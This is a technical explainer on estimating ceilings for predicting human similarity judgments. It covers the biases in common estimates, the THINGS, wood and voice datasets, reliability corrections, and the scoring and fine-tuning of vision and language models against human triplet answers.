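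Suppose a question splits the population 70/30, so its true ceiling is 70%, and three people answer it. All three agree 37% of the time, so the most common answer has a 100% share. Otherwise they split 2–1, and its share is 67%. The average share is 79%, which is 9 percentage points above the true ceiling.

We can also predict each person's answer from the other two people's answers, tossing a coin when those two disagree. Both choose the popular answer 49% of the time, and the prediction is then right with probability 70%. Both choose the unpopular answer 9% of the time, and the prediction is then right with probability 30%. They disagree the remaining 42% of the time, and the coin toss is right half the time. Overall, the prediction is right 58% of the time. This equals the pairwise agreement, because following two people and breaking ties at random is equivalent to copying one of them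 at random.

| Answers per question | Largest share, true split 50/50 | Largest share, true split 70/30 | Predicting each rater from the others, 70/30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 79% | 58% |
| 3 | 75% | 79% | 58% |
| 4 | 69% | 75% | 61% |
| 10 | 62% | 71% | 66% |
| 25 | 58% | 70% | 69% |

The largest share overestimates the ceiling because the same answers are used to choose the prediction and to score it. If two people answer a 50/50 question, they agree half the time, and the estimated ceiling is then 100%. The error is worst for near-ties. With 25 answers, it averages 8 points for an even split, under 2 points for 60/40 and about 0.1 points for 70/30. An odd-one-out question has three options, any of which can lead by chance. If people are evenly divided among all three, the largest share of 25 answers averages about 43% instead of 33%.

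Predicting each person's answer from the others' answers avoids this error, but the majority in a small group sometimes differs from the majority in the population. Always predicting the population's majority answer would be right more often, so this estimate of the ceiling is too low. The exceptions are questions on which the population is evenly split, where every prediction is right half the time, and questions on which it is unanimous.

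No fixed set of predictions can beat the average largest share on the answers used to calculate it, however the researchers recruited the raters. But it is an upper estimate of the ceiling for people in general only if the raters are a random sample of those people. The lower estimate, which comes from predicting raters from one another, also requires their answers to be independent. If someone answers from two accounts, the second account helps predict the first, and the estimate can exceed the ceiling. Chance can also push it above the ceiling in a small sample.

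### Narrowing the range

No formula can remove the bias completely for every question. If people split *p* to 1 − *p* on a question, the expected value of any estimate calculated from *n* answers is a polynomial in *p*. The ceiling is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, which has a sharp corner at one half, so no polynomial can equal it for every *p*. Researchers therefore have to either make an assumption about how the splits vary between questions or report a range.

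The wood veneer data show how much correcting for chance can matter. The four answers per triplet in *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials* were unanimous on 47% of the triplets, split 3–1 on 36% and split 2–2 on 17%. The researchers concluded that people were consistent on 83% of the triplets, but at least three of four coin tosses also match 62.5% of the time.

The average largest share is 82.4%. That is already suspicious, because the pairwise agreement of 70.5% allows a ceiling of at most 82.0%. Predicting each rater from the other three gives 73.7%. (A 3–1 split contributes three correct predictions out of four. A 2–2 split contributes none, because each person sees two others on the opposite side and only one on their own.)

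The counts contain more information than either average uses. With four answers per triplet, they determine the average of the squared majority margin and the average of its fourth power, but many mixtures of triplets share those two averages. At one extreme, 40% of the triplets could be even splits and 60% could split 91/9, for a ceiling of 74.8%. At the other, 24% could be unanimous and 76% could split about 74/26, for a ceiling of 79.9%. Both mixtures would produce the observed counts, and every other mixture that would do so has a ceiling within this range.

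Assuming a smooth distribution of splits gives a single estimate of the ceiling. A symmetric beta distribution, a flexible curve on the interval from 0 to 1, fits the counts almost perfectly when its one parameter is set to match the pairwise agreement, and it implies a ceiling of 78.2%. Another estimate comes from extrapolating to more answers. The average largest share is 82.4% with all four answers and would be 85.2% with only two. If the remaining bias halves each time the number of answers doubles, the estimate would level off at 79.5%.

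| Method applied to the wood answers | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|
| Predict each rater from the other three | 73.7% |
| Range compatible with the counts | 74.8–79.9% |
| Beta distribution | 78.2% |
| Extrapolation from two and four answers | 79.5% |
| Average largest share | 82.4% |

Sampling error is about one point either way for the last row and probably similar for the others. Even so, both simple estimates are several points from the most likely ceiling. More sophisticated methods narrow the range using the same data.

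The same bias affects estimates of the Bayes error. The method from *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* underestimates the error when each item's label shares come from only a handful of labels. Inoshita's work on emotion labels corrects its ceilings for this bias.

### Ceilings for rankings and graded scores

Golan and colleagues used the two simple estimates for their sentence pairs. For the lower one, they predicted each person's answer from the majority of the nine others in the group. For the upper one, they included the person's own answer in the majority, which gives the average share of people who chose the most common answer. If the population splits 70/30 on a question, groups of ten would give a lower estimate of 66% and an upper estimate of 71% on average.

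The same approach works for rankings. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) asked people to arrange six pairs of faces at a time from most to least alike, and scored predictions by rank correlation. Twelve people judged each set of faces. For the upper estimate, they averaged all twelve people's ranks, put the six pairs in order of the average, and correlated this order with each person's. For the lower estimate, they left the person they were predicting out of the average.

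Averaging ranks is a good way to find the best prediction. Without ties, the rank correlation depends only on the sum of squared differences between ranks, so the order of the average ranks has the highest average correlation. Guo and colleagues also had each person do every trial twice and averaged the two responses. This removes some of each person's inconsistency, so the resulting ceiling applies to averaged responses and is probably higher than one for single responses.

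The upper estimate can be well above zero even if people share nothing. Tan and Deng checked this with brain recordings from 61 people. For each person, they calculated how different the responses to every pair of street scenes were, then correlated this pattern of differences with the group average. Before a picture appeared, people had nothing to agree on, yet the average correlation was 0.128. This equals 1/√61, the value expected if each person correlated with the average only by being part of it. When the researchers compared each person with the average of the others instead, the correlation was zero. By the same formula, twelve people ranking faces at random would have an upper estimate a little under 0.3.

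When the target is a proportion or an average rating, researchers often use split-half reliability. They divide the raters into two random halves, calculate each item's average in both, and correlate the averages across items. Half the raters give noisier averages than all of them, so the Spearman–Brown formula raises the correlation to what two full-sized groups would be expected to reach:

$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2r_{\text{half}}}{1+r_{\text{half}}}$$

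Tang and Groh (2026) applied this in *VIPBench* to 124,876 judgments of whether two recordings were of the same speaker. The target for each of 9,800 pairs of recordings was the proportion of listeners who answered "same". The corrected reliability was 0.705, which they used as the highest R² (the share of variance explained) that a model could reach. An observed proportion is the true proportion plus sampling noise, and reliability is the share of the variance that is not noise, so even a perfect model would explain only that share. The corresponding ceiling on the correlation is √0.705, or 0.84.

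Such a ceiling rises with the number of raters. In the voice data, reliability was 0.87 for pairs of two real recordings of the same speaker and 0.58 for pairs of a real recording and an AI clone of the speaker's voice. The real pairs had about 40 judgments each and the clone pairs about 10. The general Spearman–Brown formula predicts a reliability of about 0.63 for the real pairs with 10 judgments each, so most of the difference comes from the amount of data rather than from greater disagreement about clones.

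Reliability also depends on how much the items differ. When both clips came from the same recording, 91% of responses were "same", but reliability was only 0.59 despite about 37 judgments per pair. Nearly all these pairs had similar proportions of "same" responses, so noise made up much of the variation between pairs and lowered the correlation between the two halves of the data. A high ceiling for predicting the average also does not mean that individuals are predictable. Tan and Deng's participants rated the streets on nine scales, such as safety and beauty, and the average ratings had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.98. With 63 raters, that is consistent with a reliability of only 0.20 to 0.44 for a single person's ratings.

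Correction for attenuation uses reliability to adjust the model's score instead of the ceiling. It divides the observed correlation by the square root of the target's reliability to estimate the correlation with noise-free averages, which can be at most 1. Tan and Deng found a correlation of 0.390 between their best model and the average brain response pattern, which had a reliability of 0.732, so the corrected correlation is 0.390/√0.732, or 0.456. Dividing R² by reliability, as Tang and Groh do, is the same correction in squared form. Both versions assume that the two halves of the raters make independent errors. Splitting the data by rater instead of by answer helps keep the errors independent, especially in a dataset like the voice one, where the ten most active listeners gave 30% of the judgments.

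Estimates of the lowest possible log loss are also biased. With few answers per question, people tend to look more unanimous than they are, so the entropy of the observed shares is too low on average. For *K* options and *n* answers, the shortfall is roughly (*K* − 1)/(2*n*), or 0.04 for an odd-one-out question with 25 answers. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured the KL divergence between a model's probabilities and the observed shares. Because of this bias, even a model with exactly the right probabilities would have an average divergence of about 0.04 on their test, not zero.

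### The THINGS ceilings between people

Hebart and colleagues calculated three ceilings from different people's answers, each with its own 1,000 random triplets.

| Set of triplets | Answers per triplet before screening | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 25 | 68.91% ± 1.07 |
| Later collection, also used for same-person repeats | 40 | 68.74% ± 1.07 |
| Later collection, new triplets | 40 | 67.67% ± 1.08 |

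All three are averages of the largest share. The similar results suggest that answer quality did not change between the original and later collections.

They do not define the margins, which are too wide to be standard errors. The share of answers that went to the most common choice for a triplet must be between one third and 1, so its standard deviation cannot exceed 33.3 points, and the standard error of an average over 1,000 triplets cannot exceed 1.05 points. The margins look like 95% intervals for variation between triplets, and they probably do not include the full effect of recruiting different people.

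Hebart and colleagues note that their method slightly overestimates the ceiling. The size of the error depends on how many triplets are near-ties. If one triplet in five were an even split between two objects and the rest had clear winners, the estimate from 25 answers per triplet would be about 1.6 percentage points too high. Screening would have increased the error a little by reducing the number of answers. About 88,000 of the 105,000 between-person answers remained. If the losses were spread evenly, that left roughly 21 answers per triplet in the original set and 34 in the later sets.

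Muttenthaler and colleagues give a ceiling of 67.3% for THINGS, 1.6 points below the 68.9% for the original collection. Neither paper explains the difference. The formula is not the reason, because both papers average the largest share over 1,000 random triplets with 25 answers each. Sampling error is also unlikely to be the reason, because two independent samples of 1,000 triplets would differ by that much only about one time in twenty, and the two papers seem to use the same sample.

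Screening most likely explains the difference between the two ceiling estimates. Hebart and colleagues updated their exclusion rules for the larger collection and applied them separately to each batch, and removing careless workers would raise the ceiling. Having fewer answers per triplet would also raise it. The difference matters because good embeddings score within about five points of either estimate.

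### Asking the same person twice

Hebart and colleagues used the 1,000 triplets in the middle row of the table to measure how often the same person repeats an answer. About 37,000 answers, or 18,500 pairs, remained after screening. Agreement was 86.34% ± 0.46, compared with 68.74% between different people.

The paper doesn't make clear how the researchers calculated this figure. The results section seems to describe it as the share of second answers that matched the first. But the methods section describes only one calculation for all the ceilings, based on the most frequent choice. Applied to one person's two answers, that calculation would count a match as 100% and a mismatch as 50%, so an average of 86.3% would mean that only 72.7% of the pairs of answers matched.

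The reported margin of 0.46 points is weak evidence for the second possibility. With 18,500 pairs and a match rate of 86.3%, chance alone would give a 95% margin of about 0.49 points, and differences between easy and hard triplets would make it wider. Counting mismatches as 50% halves the chance variation, so those differences could account for the rest of the reported margin.

Neither calculation gives the within-person ceiling, which is the highest accuracy a predictor could reach if given each person's own choice probabilities. The match rate is too low for the same reason that pairwise agreement between people is. Counting mismatches as 50% gives an estimate that is too high, because it averages the share of the most common answer when each person has answered each triplet only twice. For someone clicking at random among three objects, it would give 67%, although the true ceiling is 33%.

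The next table shows what each calculation would imply, ignoring any effect of memory. The last column estimates the result of the same calculation for pairs of answers from different people. It is a range because the 68.74% ceiling is consistent with two people agreeing anywhere from about 52% to 69% of the time.

| How the 86.3% was calculated | Pairs that match | Within-person ceiling | Same calculation, different people |
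|---|---|---|---|
| Share of matching pairs | 86.3% | 86–93% | 52–69% |
| Match counts as 100%, mismatch as 50% | 72.7% | 73–85% | 76–84% |

The 17.6-point gap between 86.3% and 68.7% compares two answers from one person with several dozen answers from different people. A like-for-like comparison gives a gap of 18 to 34 points if the 86.3% is a match rate, and 2 to 10 points if it is not.

Memory could account for some of this gap. The repeats came 16 to 20 triplets after the first showing, which is about a minute at the median response time of 2.8 seconds plus a half-second pause.

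Memory could explain the whole gap if people copied their first answer on enough of the repeats and otherwise agreed with themselves no more often than with a stranger. They would have to copy on 56% to 71% of the repeats to produce a match rate of 86.3%, which seems like a lot for ordinary objects in a task with a new triplet every few seconds. They would have to copy on only 13% to 43% to produce a match rate of 72.7%, which is much easier to believe.

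The THINGS figures are strong evidence of individual differences under one calculation and fairly weak evidence under the other. Results from Li and colleagues and from Higashi make it likely that the differences are real. But both studies used faces, so they do not show how large the differences are for the THINGS objects.

Even if people don't remember their earlier answers, a gap measured within one session may overstate how much they differ in lasting ways. Someone who happens to start sorting by colour may keep doing so for a few minutes, then sort by function the next day. A predictor could still use this habit within the session, for instance by looking at the person's last few answers, but a profile from last month would not help.

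Collecting the repeats on different days would reduce both problems. Asking each person more than twice would also narrow the range for the within-person ceiling, as the four answers per triplet did for wood. Tang and Groh could not estimate a within-person ceiling because no listener in the voice study judged the same pair twice.

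## Comparing a model's score with the ceiling

An accuracy of 64% on odd-one-out questions is poor if the ceiling is 90%, but close to the best possible if the ceiling is 65%. To interpret a score, researchers need a ceiling for the same target, information and kind of question. They also need to know how accurate guessing would be.

### From a raw score to a share of the distance

1. State what the model has to predict, such as one rater's answer or the majority answer, and what information it receives.
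2. Give the raw score on answers that played no part in fitting the model or choosing its settings.
3. Give the floor, which is the best score possible without looking at the objects. It is usually 1 divided by the number of options.
4. Give the ceiling, with a lower and an upper estimate.
5. Calculate how much of the distance from floor to ceiling the model covers:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

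6. Resample the questions and repeat the calculation to get an interval for the share.

Subtracting the floor matters because random guessing is right 33.3% of the time. On THINGS, VICE scored 63.8% and the estimated ceiling was 67.3%. VICE's score is 95% of the ceiling, but random guessing reaches 50% by the same measure. With the floor subtracted, VICE covers (63.8 − 33.3)/(67.3 − 33.3), or 90%, of the distance from guessing to the ceiling.

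Muttenthaler and colleagues tested VICE and SPoSE on THINGS and on adjectives, and Hebart and colleagues tested SPoSE on the original and the larger THINGS collections.

| Test | Score | Ceiling | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS, VICE | 63.8% | 67.3% | 90% |
| THINGS, SPoSE | 63.7% | 67.3% | 89% |
| Adjectives, VICE | 55.9% | 60.7% | 82% |
| Adjectives, SPoSE | 56.2% | 60.7% | 84% |
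| Original THINGS collection (Hebart and colleagues), SPoSE | 64.6% | 68.9% | 88% |
| Larger THINGS collection (Hebart and colleagues), SPoSE | 64.1% | 67.7% or 68.7% | 90% or 87% |

In raw points, VICE's gap to the ceiling is only slightly larger on the adjectives (4.8) than on THINGS (3.5). But raters disagree more about adjectives, so the ceiling there is only 27 points above guessing, compared with 34 for THINGS. Muttenthaler and colleagues report accuracies of 69.3% and 69.8% for the foods but give no ceiling, so those scores can't be compared with one.

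None of the shares is very precise. A ceiling from 1,000 triplets has a margin of about 1.1 points either way, so VICE's 90% could be anywhere from 87% to 93%. The average largest share also tends to overstate the ceiling. A moderate number of near-ties could make it 1.6 points too high, in which case VICE's share of the ceiling would be 94%. Part of the sampling error cancels when the score and the ceiling come from the same questions, because a sample with many easy questions raises both. Resampling the two together accounts for this.

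### Finding the missing points

A model loses accuracy only on questions where it picks something other than the majority answer. The loss is the difference between the two choice probabilities, so over *N* questions

$$\text{ceiling} - \text{expected score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(p_{i,\text{majority}} - p_{i,\text{picked}}\right)$$

A model that picks the minority answer loses 2 points on a 51/49 question and 80 points on a 90/10 question. VICE's 3.5-point shortfall could come from losing 50 points on 7% of the questions, or 10 points on 35% of them. Researchers who have repeated answers to each question can sort the questions by loss and read those with the largest losses. Large losses on clear-cut questions suggest a fault in the model. Many small losses are harder to interpret, because on a near-tie the most frequent of 25 answers may not be the true majority answer, and the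 model may have been right.

| Possible cause | Check | Evidence on THINGS |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Refit with more answers and see whether the score on new answers rises | Three times as many answers brought no gain |
| Too few dimensions | Refit with more dimensions | 66 dimensions did no better than 49 |
| Poor optimisation | Refit from other random starts, and fit simulated answers from a known map | VICE and SPoSE train differently but score within 0.1 points of each other |
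| Wrong geometry | Try a more flexible predictor, and look for answers that no distance can explain | VICE and SPoSE share one formula, so their agreement is no evidence |
| Error in the ceiling | Correct the estimate for bias and collect more repeats | Could plausibly explain nearly half of the 3.5 points |

Only one comparison tests the effect of data and dimensions, and both increased together in it. Still, if a shortage of either had been lowering SPoSE's score much, the score should have risen. The main remaining possible explanations for SPoSE's shortfall are the formula and the ceiling itself.

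A training score much higher than the test score is also a sign of too little data for the number of dimensions. In *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials*, the embedding predicted 76.0% of the training answers and 76.9% of the test answers, so there is no sign of that problem.

### What the worst-case theorems imply

Two theorems in *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch*, which make fitting a map seem almost hopeless, both depend on assumptions that are far from a typical study of similarity.

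The hardness theorem relies on the Unique Games Conjecture, a standard assumption in research on approximation. If the conjecture holds, it is NP-hard to distinguish triplet sets where some map satisfies nearly all the triplets from sets where no map, in any number of dimensions, satisfies more than slightly over half. So unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee noticeably more than the 50% that a random map satisfies on average, even when a nearly perfect map exists.

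This rules out a guarantee for all possible sets, but it does not imply a low score on any particular set. The wood embedding reached about 77% on two-option questions with an ordinary fitting method. For people's answers, random starts and simulations are better evidence about optimisation than the theorem.

The theorem on dimensions applies when the number of dimensions *D* is at least 240. For any such *D*, some triplet sets fit perfectly in *D* dimensions, but any map with fewer than a certain fraction of *D* dimensions satisfies at most slightly over half of the triplets. That fraction shrinks as the limit is set closer to half. To build these sets, the researchers draw about *nD*/240 random triplets for *n* objects and give each a random answer. The triplets are so sparse that they seldom contradict one another, and *D* dimensions leave enough freedom to satisfy them all. At *D* = 240,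 there is only one triplet per object. The number of objects must also be large compared with *D*², which is at least 57,600.

The theorem therefore limits how well a map can fit the answers it was given. Because those answers are coin tosses, even a map that satisfies all of them would predict new answers no better than chance, and a held-out score would show this. THINGS also has over 2,500 answers per object, so a map can fit much less of the noise.

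The researchers also ran a more realistic simulation. They scattered 1,000 points on a sphere in 128 to 1,024 dimensions, generated a million error-free triplets from the distances, and fitted maps with fewer dimensions. Maps with about 5% of the true number of dimensions were roughly 72% accurate. A severe shortage of dimensions therefore lowers accuracy substantially, but need not lower it to the level of guessing. The sphere is an unfavourable case because every direction matters equally. In the THINGS embedding, some directions matter much more than others, so leaving out the least important ones should reduce accuracy less.

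### Testing whether any distance fits

Adding dimensions cannot make a map fit every majority answer if those answers form a circle. For example, no set of distances fits if most people say *a* is more like *b* than *c*, *b* is more like *c* than *a*, and *c* is more like *a* than *b*. If there are no circles of any length, some map fits all the majority answers, although it may need as many dimensions as there are objects.

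*Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (Victor, Aguilar and Waraich, 2025) develops a test for these circles that applies to each set of three objects. The test assumes only that people choose the closer option more than half of the time, so it doesn't require a formula for turning distances into choice probabilities.

1. Ask all three anchored questions several times, and write the answers so that "yes" always goes the same way round the circle.
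2. For each question, use the answers to calculate $u_i$, the probability that the true share of "yes" is above one half.
3. Calculate the probability that a distance can fit:

$$1 - u_1u_2u_3 - (1-u_1)(1-u_2)(1-u_3)$$

The two subtracted terms are the probabilities of a circle in each direction. Suppose four of the five answers to each question are "yes". If all values of each choice probability were equally likely beforehand, each $u_i$ is 0.89, and the probability that a distance fits is 29%. Without any answers it would be 75%, because two of the eight possible combinations are circles.

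Victor and colleagues average the logarithm of this probability over all sets of three objects. They then compare this average with the one they get after reversing the answers to randomly chosen questions. The reversal preserves how divided people are on each question but destroys the relationships between questions. If the real data score no better than the reversed data, there is little reason to think that a distance underlies the answers.

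They also test for two kinds of tree. In an ultrametric tree, the distance between two objects is the height of their nearest common branching point, so among any three objects the two largest distances must be equal. In an additive tree, the distance is the length of the path along the branches between the two objects. A straight line counts as an additive tree, so data that fail the additive test cannot come from a one-dimensional scale either.

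In simulations with 15 objects, the circle test needed 2 to 4 answers per question when judgments were reliable and 8 to 16 when the noise was as large as a typical distance. For a fixed total number of answers, asking many questions twice gave the most information about circles and additive trees. The ultrametric test needed more repeats per question because it depends on whether a choice probability is almost exactly one half.

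Victor and colleagues applied the tests to textures, faces and the brightness of discs, with an average of five to seven answers per question from each person. They analysed one person at a time, which avoids a trap with pooled answers. Imagine three raters, each with a perfectly consistent map:

| Rater | Shortest distance | Middle | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *ab* | *bc* | *ac* |
| 2 | *bc* | *ac* | *ab* |
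| 3 | *ac* | *ab* | *bc* |

Two of the three raters match *a* with *c*, two match *c* with *b*, and two match *b* with *a*. The majority answers are circular even though each rater's answers are consistent. If pooled answers fail the test, the reason may therefore be that people need separate maps, rather than that distance is the wrong way to model similarity.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a circle can run through four or more objects even when every set of three passes. Even if there are no circles at all, a few dimensions may not be enough. The three-object test also needs anchored questions, because one odd-one-out question only ranks three pairs by how often people choose them, and a ranking cannot contain a circle. To test THINGS, which uses odd-one-out questions, researchers would have to look for longer circles across several questions. SPoSE and VICE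 use dot products, which are the same in both directions, so a circle would rule out these models too.

### Two comparisons with the wrong limit

Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, asked 18 online workers 200 anchored questions each about 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They fitted a three-dimensional map to 90% of the answers and used it to predict the rest, with 75% accuracy. They note that this matched the average agreement between people. But when each question has two options, 75% agreement is compatible with a ceiling anywhere from 75% to 85%, so the map may have reached the ceiling or gone only 71% of the way there from chance.

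Either could be true with this choice of objects. In 52% of random questions about these words, exactly one option belongs to the same category as the anchor. If raters always chose that option and split evenly on all the other questions, their agreement and the ceiling would both be 76%. A model that could only distinguish categories, such as tools and reptiles, would also score 76%. If raters instead split 90/10 on the category questions and 80/20 on the others, agreement would still be about 75%, but the ceiling would be 85%.

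Repeated questions would help decide between these possibilities. Suresh and colleagues write that they could not easily compute reliability for the triplets because each worker received a unique set. Their agreement figure may come from questions that two workers happened to share. Random draws from the 12,180 possible questions would produce about 500 such pairs of answers, enough for a rough estimate of agreement.

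In the second case, *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) gave 45 vision models 500 odd-one-out questions and counted how often each model chose the same object as people did. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 56.2%. Athreya and Malladi use the 86.3% from THINGS as the limit and describe it as how consistently people match their own most frequent answer. But Hebart and colleagues measured how consistently one person answered the same question twice within about a minute. That would be relevant to predicting a particular person's answers from their own earlier ones, which the vision models were not doing.

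The right limit depends on the target. Athreya and Malladi say they used the most frequent human choice, which is meaningful only for questions with more than one response. Most THINGS questions have only one.

| Target | Limit | GPT-5.5's share of the distance from 33.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | Near 100% | 34% |
| One random rater's answer | About 68% | 66% |
| Limit that Athreya and Malladi used | 86.3% | 43% |

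A majority answer can be perfectly predictable even when each person's answers vary. If everyone has a 70% chance of choosing a given object, each person repeats their own answer only 54% to 58% of the time, depending on how the other 30% is split between the other two objects, but a model can give the majority answer every time. This counts against Athreya and Malladi's argument that it is not meaningful for a model to match a consensus more often than people do.

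They treat the floor more carefully. One of the three positions contained the human choice in 39% of the object questions, so a model that always picked that position would beat the usual floor of 1/3. In a similar task with 120 sets of coloured chart marks, the best fixed position scored 35%. The seven open vision-language models all scored below 39% on the objects. One reached 38.6%, which might have looked like slight skill against a floor of 1/3. Showing each question three times, with every object once in every position, would lower this strategy's score to exactly 1/3.

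### What a score near the ceiling leaves open

Accuracy doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on which answer gets the highest probability. A model that gave the majority answer a probability of 99% on every THINGS question would reach the accuracy ceiling, but its log loss would be about 1.74, worse than the 1.10 for guessing.

Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore also report the average divergence between the observed answer shares and the model's probabilities. On THINGS it was 0.100 for VICE, 0.103 for SPoSE and 0.366 for guessing. Even perfect probabilities would give about 0.04 on this test, so VICE achieves 82% of the possible improvement over guessing, (0.366 − 0.100)/(0.366 − 0.04), compared with 90% when measured by accuracy. Its log loss is about 0.83, and perfect probabilities would give about 0.77.

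The two measures can also rank datasets differently. VICE's divergence on the adjectives was 0.083, lower than on THINGS, although its accuracy was further from the ceiling. (The paper gives exactly the same guessing value, 0.366, for both datasets. That would be quite a coincidence, given how much more people disagree about the adjectives, so a normalised comparison seems risky.)

An average divergence does not show whether a model is too confident or too cautious. To find out, researchers can take the answers the model gives about an 80% probability and check whether people choose them about 80% of the time.

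The 67.3% ceiling applies to predictors that receive only the question. If memory effects are ignored, the ceiling for a predictor that also has each person's choice probabilities could be between 73% and 93%, depending on how Hebart and colleagues calculated their 86.3%. VICE covers between 51% and 77% of the distance from chance to that ceiling.

**New objects.** The test questions combine the same 1,854 objects in new ways, and VICE has no coordinates for any others. To test a model on new objects, researchers have to keep every question about some objects out of training and predict those objects' coordinates from something else, such as a photograph. The drop in accuracy can be small. In Higashi's face experiment, the personalised model's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 62.9% on new faces.

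On the foods, VICE used 5 dimensions and SPoSE used 16, yet their accuracies differed by only half a percentage point. Interpreting the dimensions therefore requires evidence beyond triplet accuracy. For example, Mahner and colleagues also compared their model's similarities for 48 objects with ratings from a separate task.

A similar problem arises when researchers compare several neural networks and assume that the one with the highest score works most like people do. They can test this assumption by simulating answers from one network, fitting every network to those answers, and counting how often the network that produced them scores highest. According to *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025), that count is realistic only if the noise in the simulation is calibrated to real data, which researchers can do with repeated human answers. If a different network often scores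 highest in the simulation, a small lead on the real data is weak evidence that the leading network works most like people do.

### Scores above the estimated ceiling

No predictor's expected accuracy can exceed the true ceiling for the information it has. A measured score can still exceed an estimated ceiling if the estimate is too low or the score is high by luck.

For the wood samples, leaving out each rater in turn gave a ceiling estimate of 73.7%, but the embedding scored 76.9%. Any model's accuracy on new answers is a lower estimate of the ceiling, so this score suggests that the true ceiling is probably in the upper part of the 74.8% to 79.9% range that fits the counts. This assumes that the researchers did not choose the best of many fits by its test score, which would have inflated the 76.9%.

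A model may also receive information that the ceiling calculation leaves out. Born and colleagues had only one answer per screen, so they treated screens with the same classes of picture as repeats, even when the photographs differed. The result estimates the ceiling for a predictor that receives only the class names. Two photographs of dogs may lead to different answers, so a model that receives the photographs could legitimately score higher. However, classes with only a few matching screens bias the estimate upward by inflating the average largest share.

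The advantage could also be an artifact of leakage, for instance when answers from one screen end up in both the training and the test data. If so, it should disappear when the researchers split the data by screen or by rater.

If a model that makes one fixed prediction per question appears to score higher than the average largest share on the same answers, there must be a mistake. The likely causes are mismatched questions, different exclusions in the two calculations, or a bug in the scoring code.

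## Using human comparisons to train and test AI systems

Developers use triplet comparisons to check whether an AI system judges similarity as people do, and can also train the system on the answers. Preference comparisons, in which people choose the better of two responses, work in much the same way and have a larger role in building language models.

### Scoring vision and language models on triplets

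A vision network turns each picture into a list of numbers, which can serve as an embedding even without being fitted to human answers. To answer an odd-one-out question, researchers compute the dot product of each pair of lists and choose the picture outside the pair with the highest value. The network's score is the share of questions on which this choice matches the human rater's.

Most networks do poorly on THINGS without adjustment. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) reports scores from 34.8%, barely above guessing, to 51.2%.

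Language models can answer triplet questions in words. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked 77 open models 35,000 anchored questions each about 128 THINGS objects. They fitted an embedding to each model's answers and measured how closely it matched the human embedding after rotation and rescaling. Models trained to follow instructions matched it better, while the number of parameters made little difference. This score compares two embeddings, so the ceiling of about 68% for predicting individual answers does not apply.

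In *Aligned Machine*, models that place text and images in one space agreed with people on 58.5% to 63.5% of comparisons between images and 51.5% to 56.1% of comparisons between images and text. These scores are modest, but they are hard to judge without knowing how often people agree with each other.

### Adjusting a model to fit human answers

The simplest adjustment replaces a picture's numbers *x* with *Wx* + *b*, where the matrix *W* and the vector *b* are the same for every picture. Researchers choose *W* and *b* to minimise the log loss on human answers, using the same softmax as SPoSE. A penalty keeps *W* close to a plain rescaling, so the network retains most of what it already learned.

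Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted the network to soft labels, which are probabilities instead of single answers. Few THINGS questions were asked more than once, so they took the probabilities from VICE, and any errors in VICE carry over into the training targets. The adjustment raised the accuracy of a large network called SigLIP-So400m from 44.2% to 61.7%. Their ceiling was 66.7%, so the network went from 33% to 85% of the way between guessing and the ceiling.

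They then used the adjusted network as a teacher for others:

1. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through the teacher and grouped them into clusters.
2. They drew 10 million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another.
3. The teacher gave a probability for each of the three possible pairs.
4. They trained the other networks to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

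The table shows accuracy on THINGS for three of the networks. As a control, the researchers repeated the process with a teacher they had not adjusted to human answers.

| Network | Original | Linear adjustment only | Retrained, unadjusted teacher | Retrained, adjusted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 34.9% | 45.5% | 47.5% | 60.5% |
| DINOv2 | 51.2% | 60.5% | 49.5% | 62.1% |
| SigLIP-B | 43.2% | 61.5% | 46.4% | 62.5% |

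Much of the gain came from the human answers, since retraining with the unadjusted teacher helped far less. The linear adjustment was nearly enough for DINOv2 and SigLIP-B, but ViT-B, which had learned only to sort pictures into labelled classes, needed retraining. The retrained networks also tended to do better on other tasks. When they classified pictures from a single example of each class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 cases.

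Human data other than triplet answers can also help. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision*, adjusted a network to match brain scans of people looking at pictures, which raised its accuracy on THINGS from 43.7% to 49.9%. As expected, this gain is smaller than the gain from training on triplet answers, because the test measures how well a model predicts those answers. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) extends training on odd-one-out answers to three-second clips of people interacting. Its test used 50 clips that appeared in no training triplet.

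### Scores at three levels of abstraction

Muttenthaler and colleagues suspected that vision networks represent fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, better than broad ones, such as that between animals and plants. To test this, they collected a dataset called Levels from 473 people, with five answers to each triplet.

| Pictures in the triplet | Original networks | Retrained networks | Human reliability score |
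|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 35.5–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| All from one category | 40.8–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70.4–93.7% | 93.1–94.2% | 89.2% |

The retrained networks beat the human score in two rows, but their target was easier to predict. The human score is how often one person matches the majority of the other four, while the networks had to match the majority of all five. On a question that splits people 70/30, one person matches the majority of four others about 61% of the time, while a model that gives the popular answer matches the majority of five 84% of the time. Inoshita has a fixed rule against interpreting such scores as superhuman performance.

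In the middle row, the networks fell short of the human score even though they had the easier target, so they seem to miss some distinctions that people make within a category.

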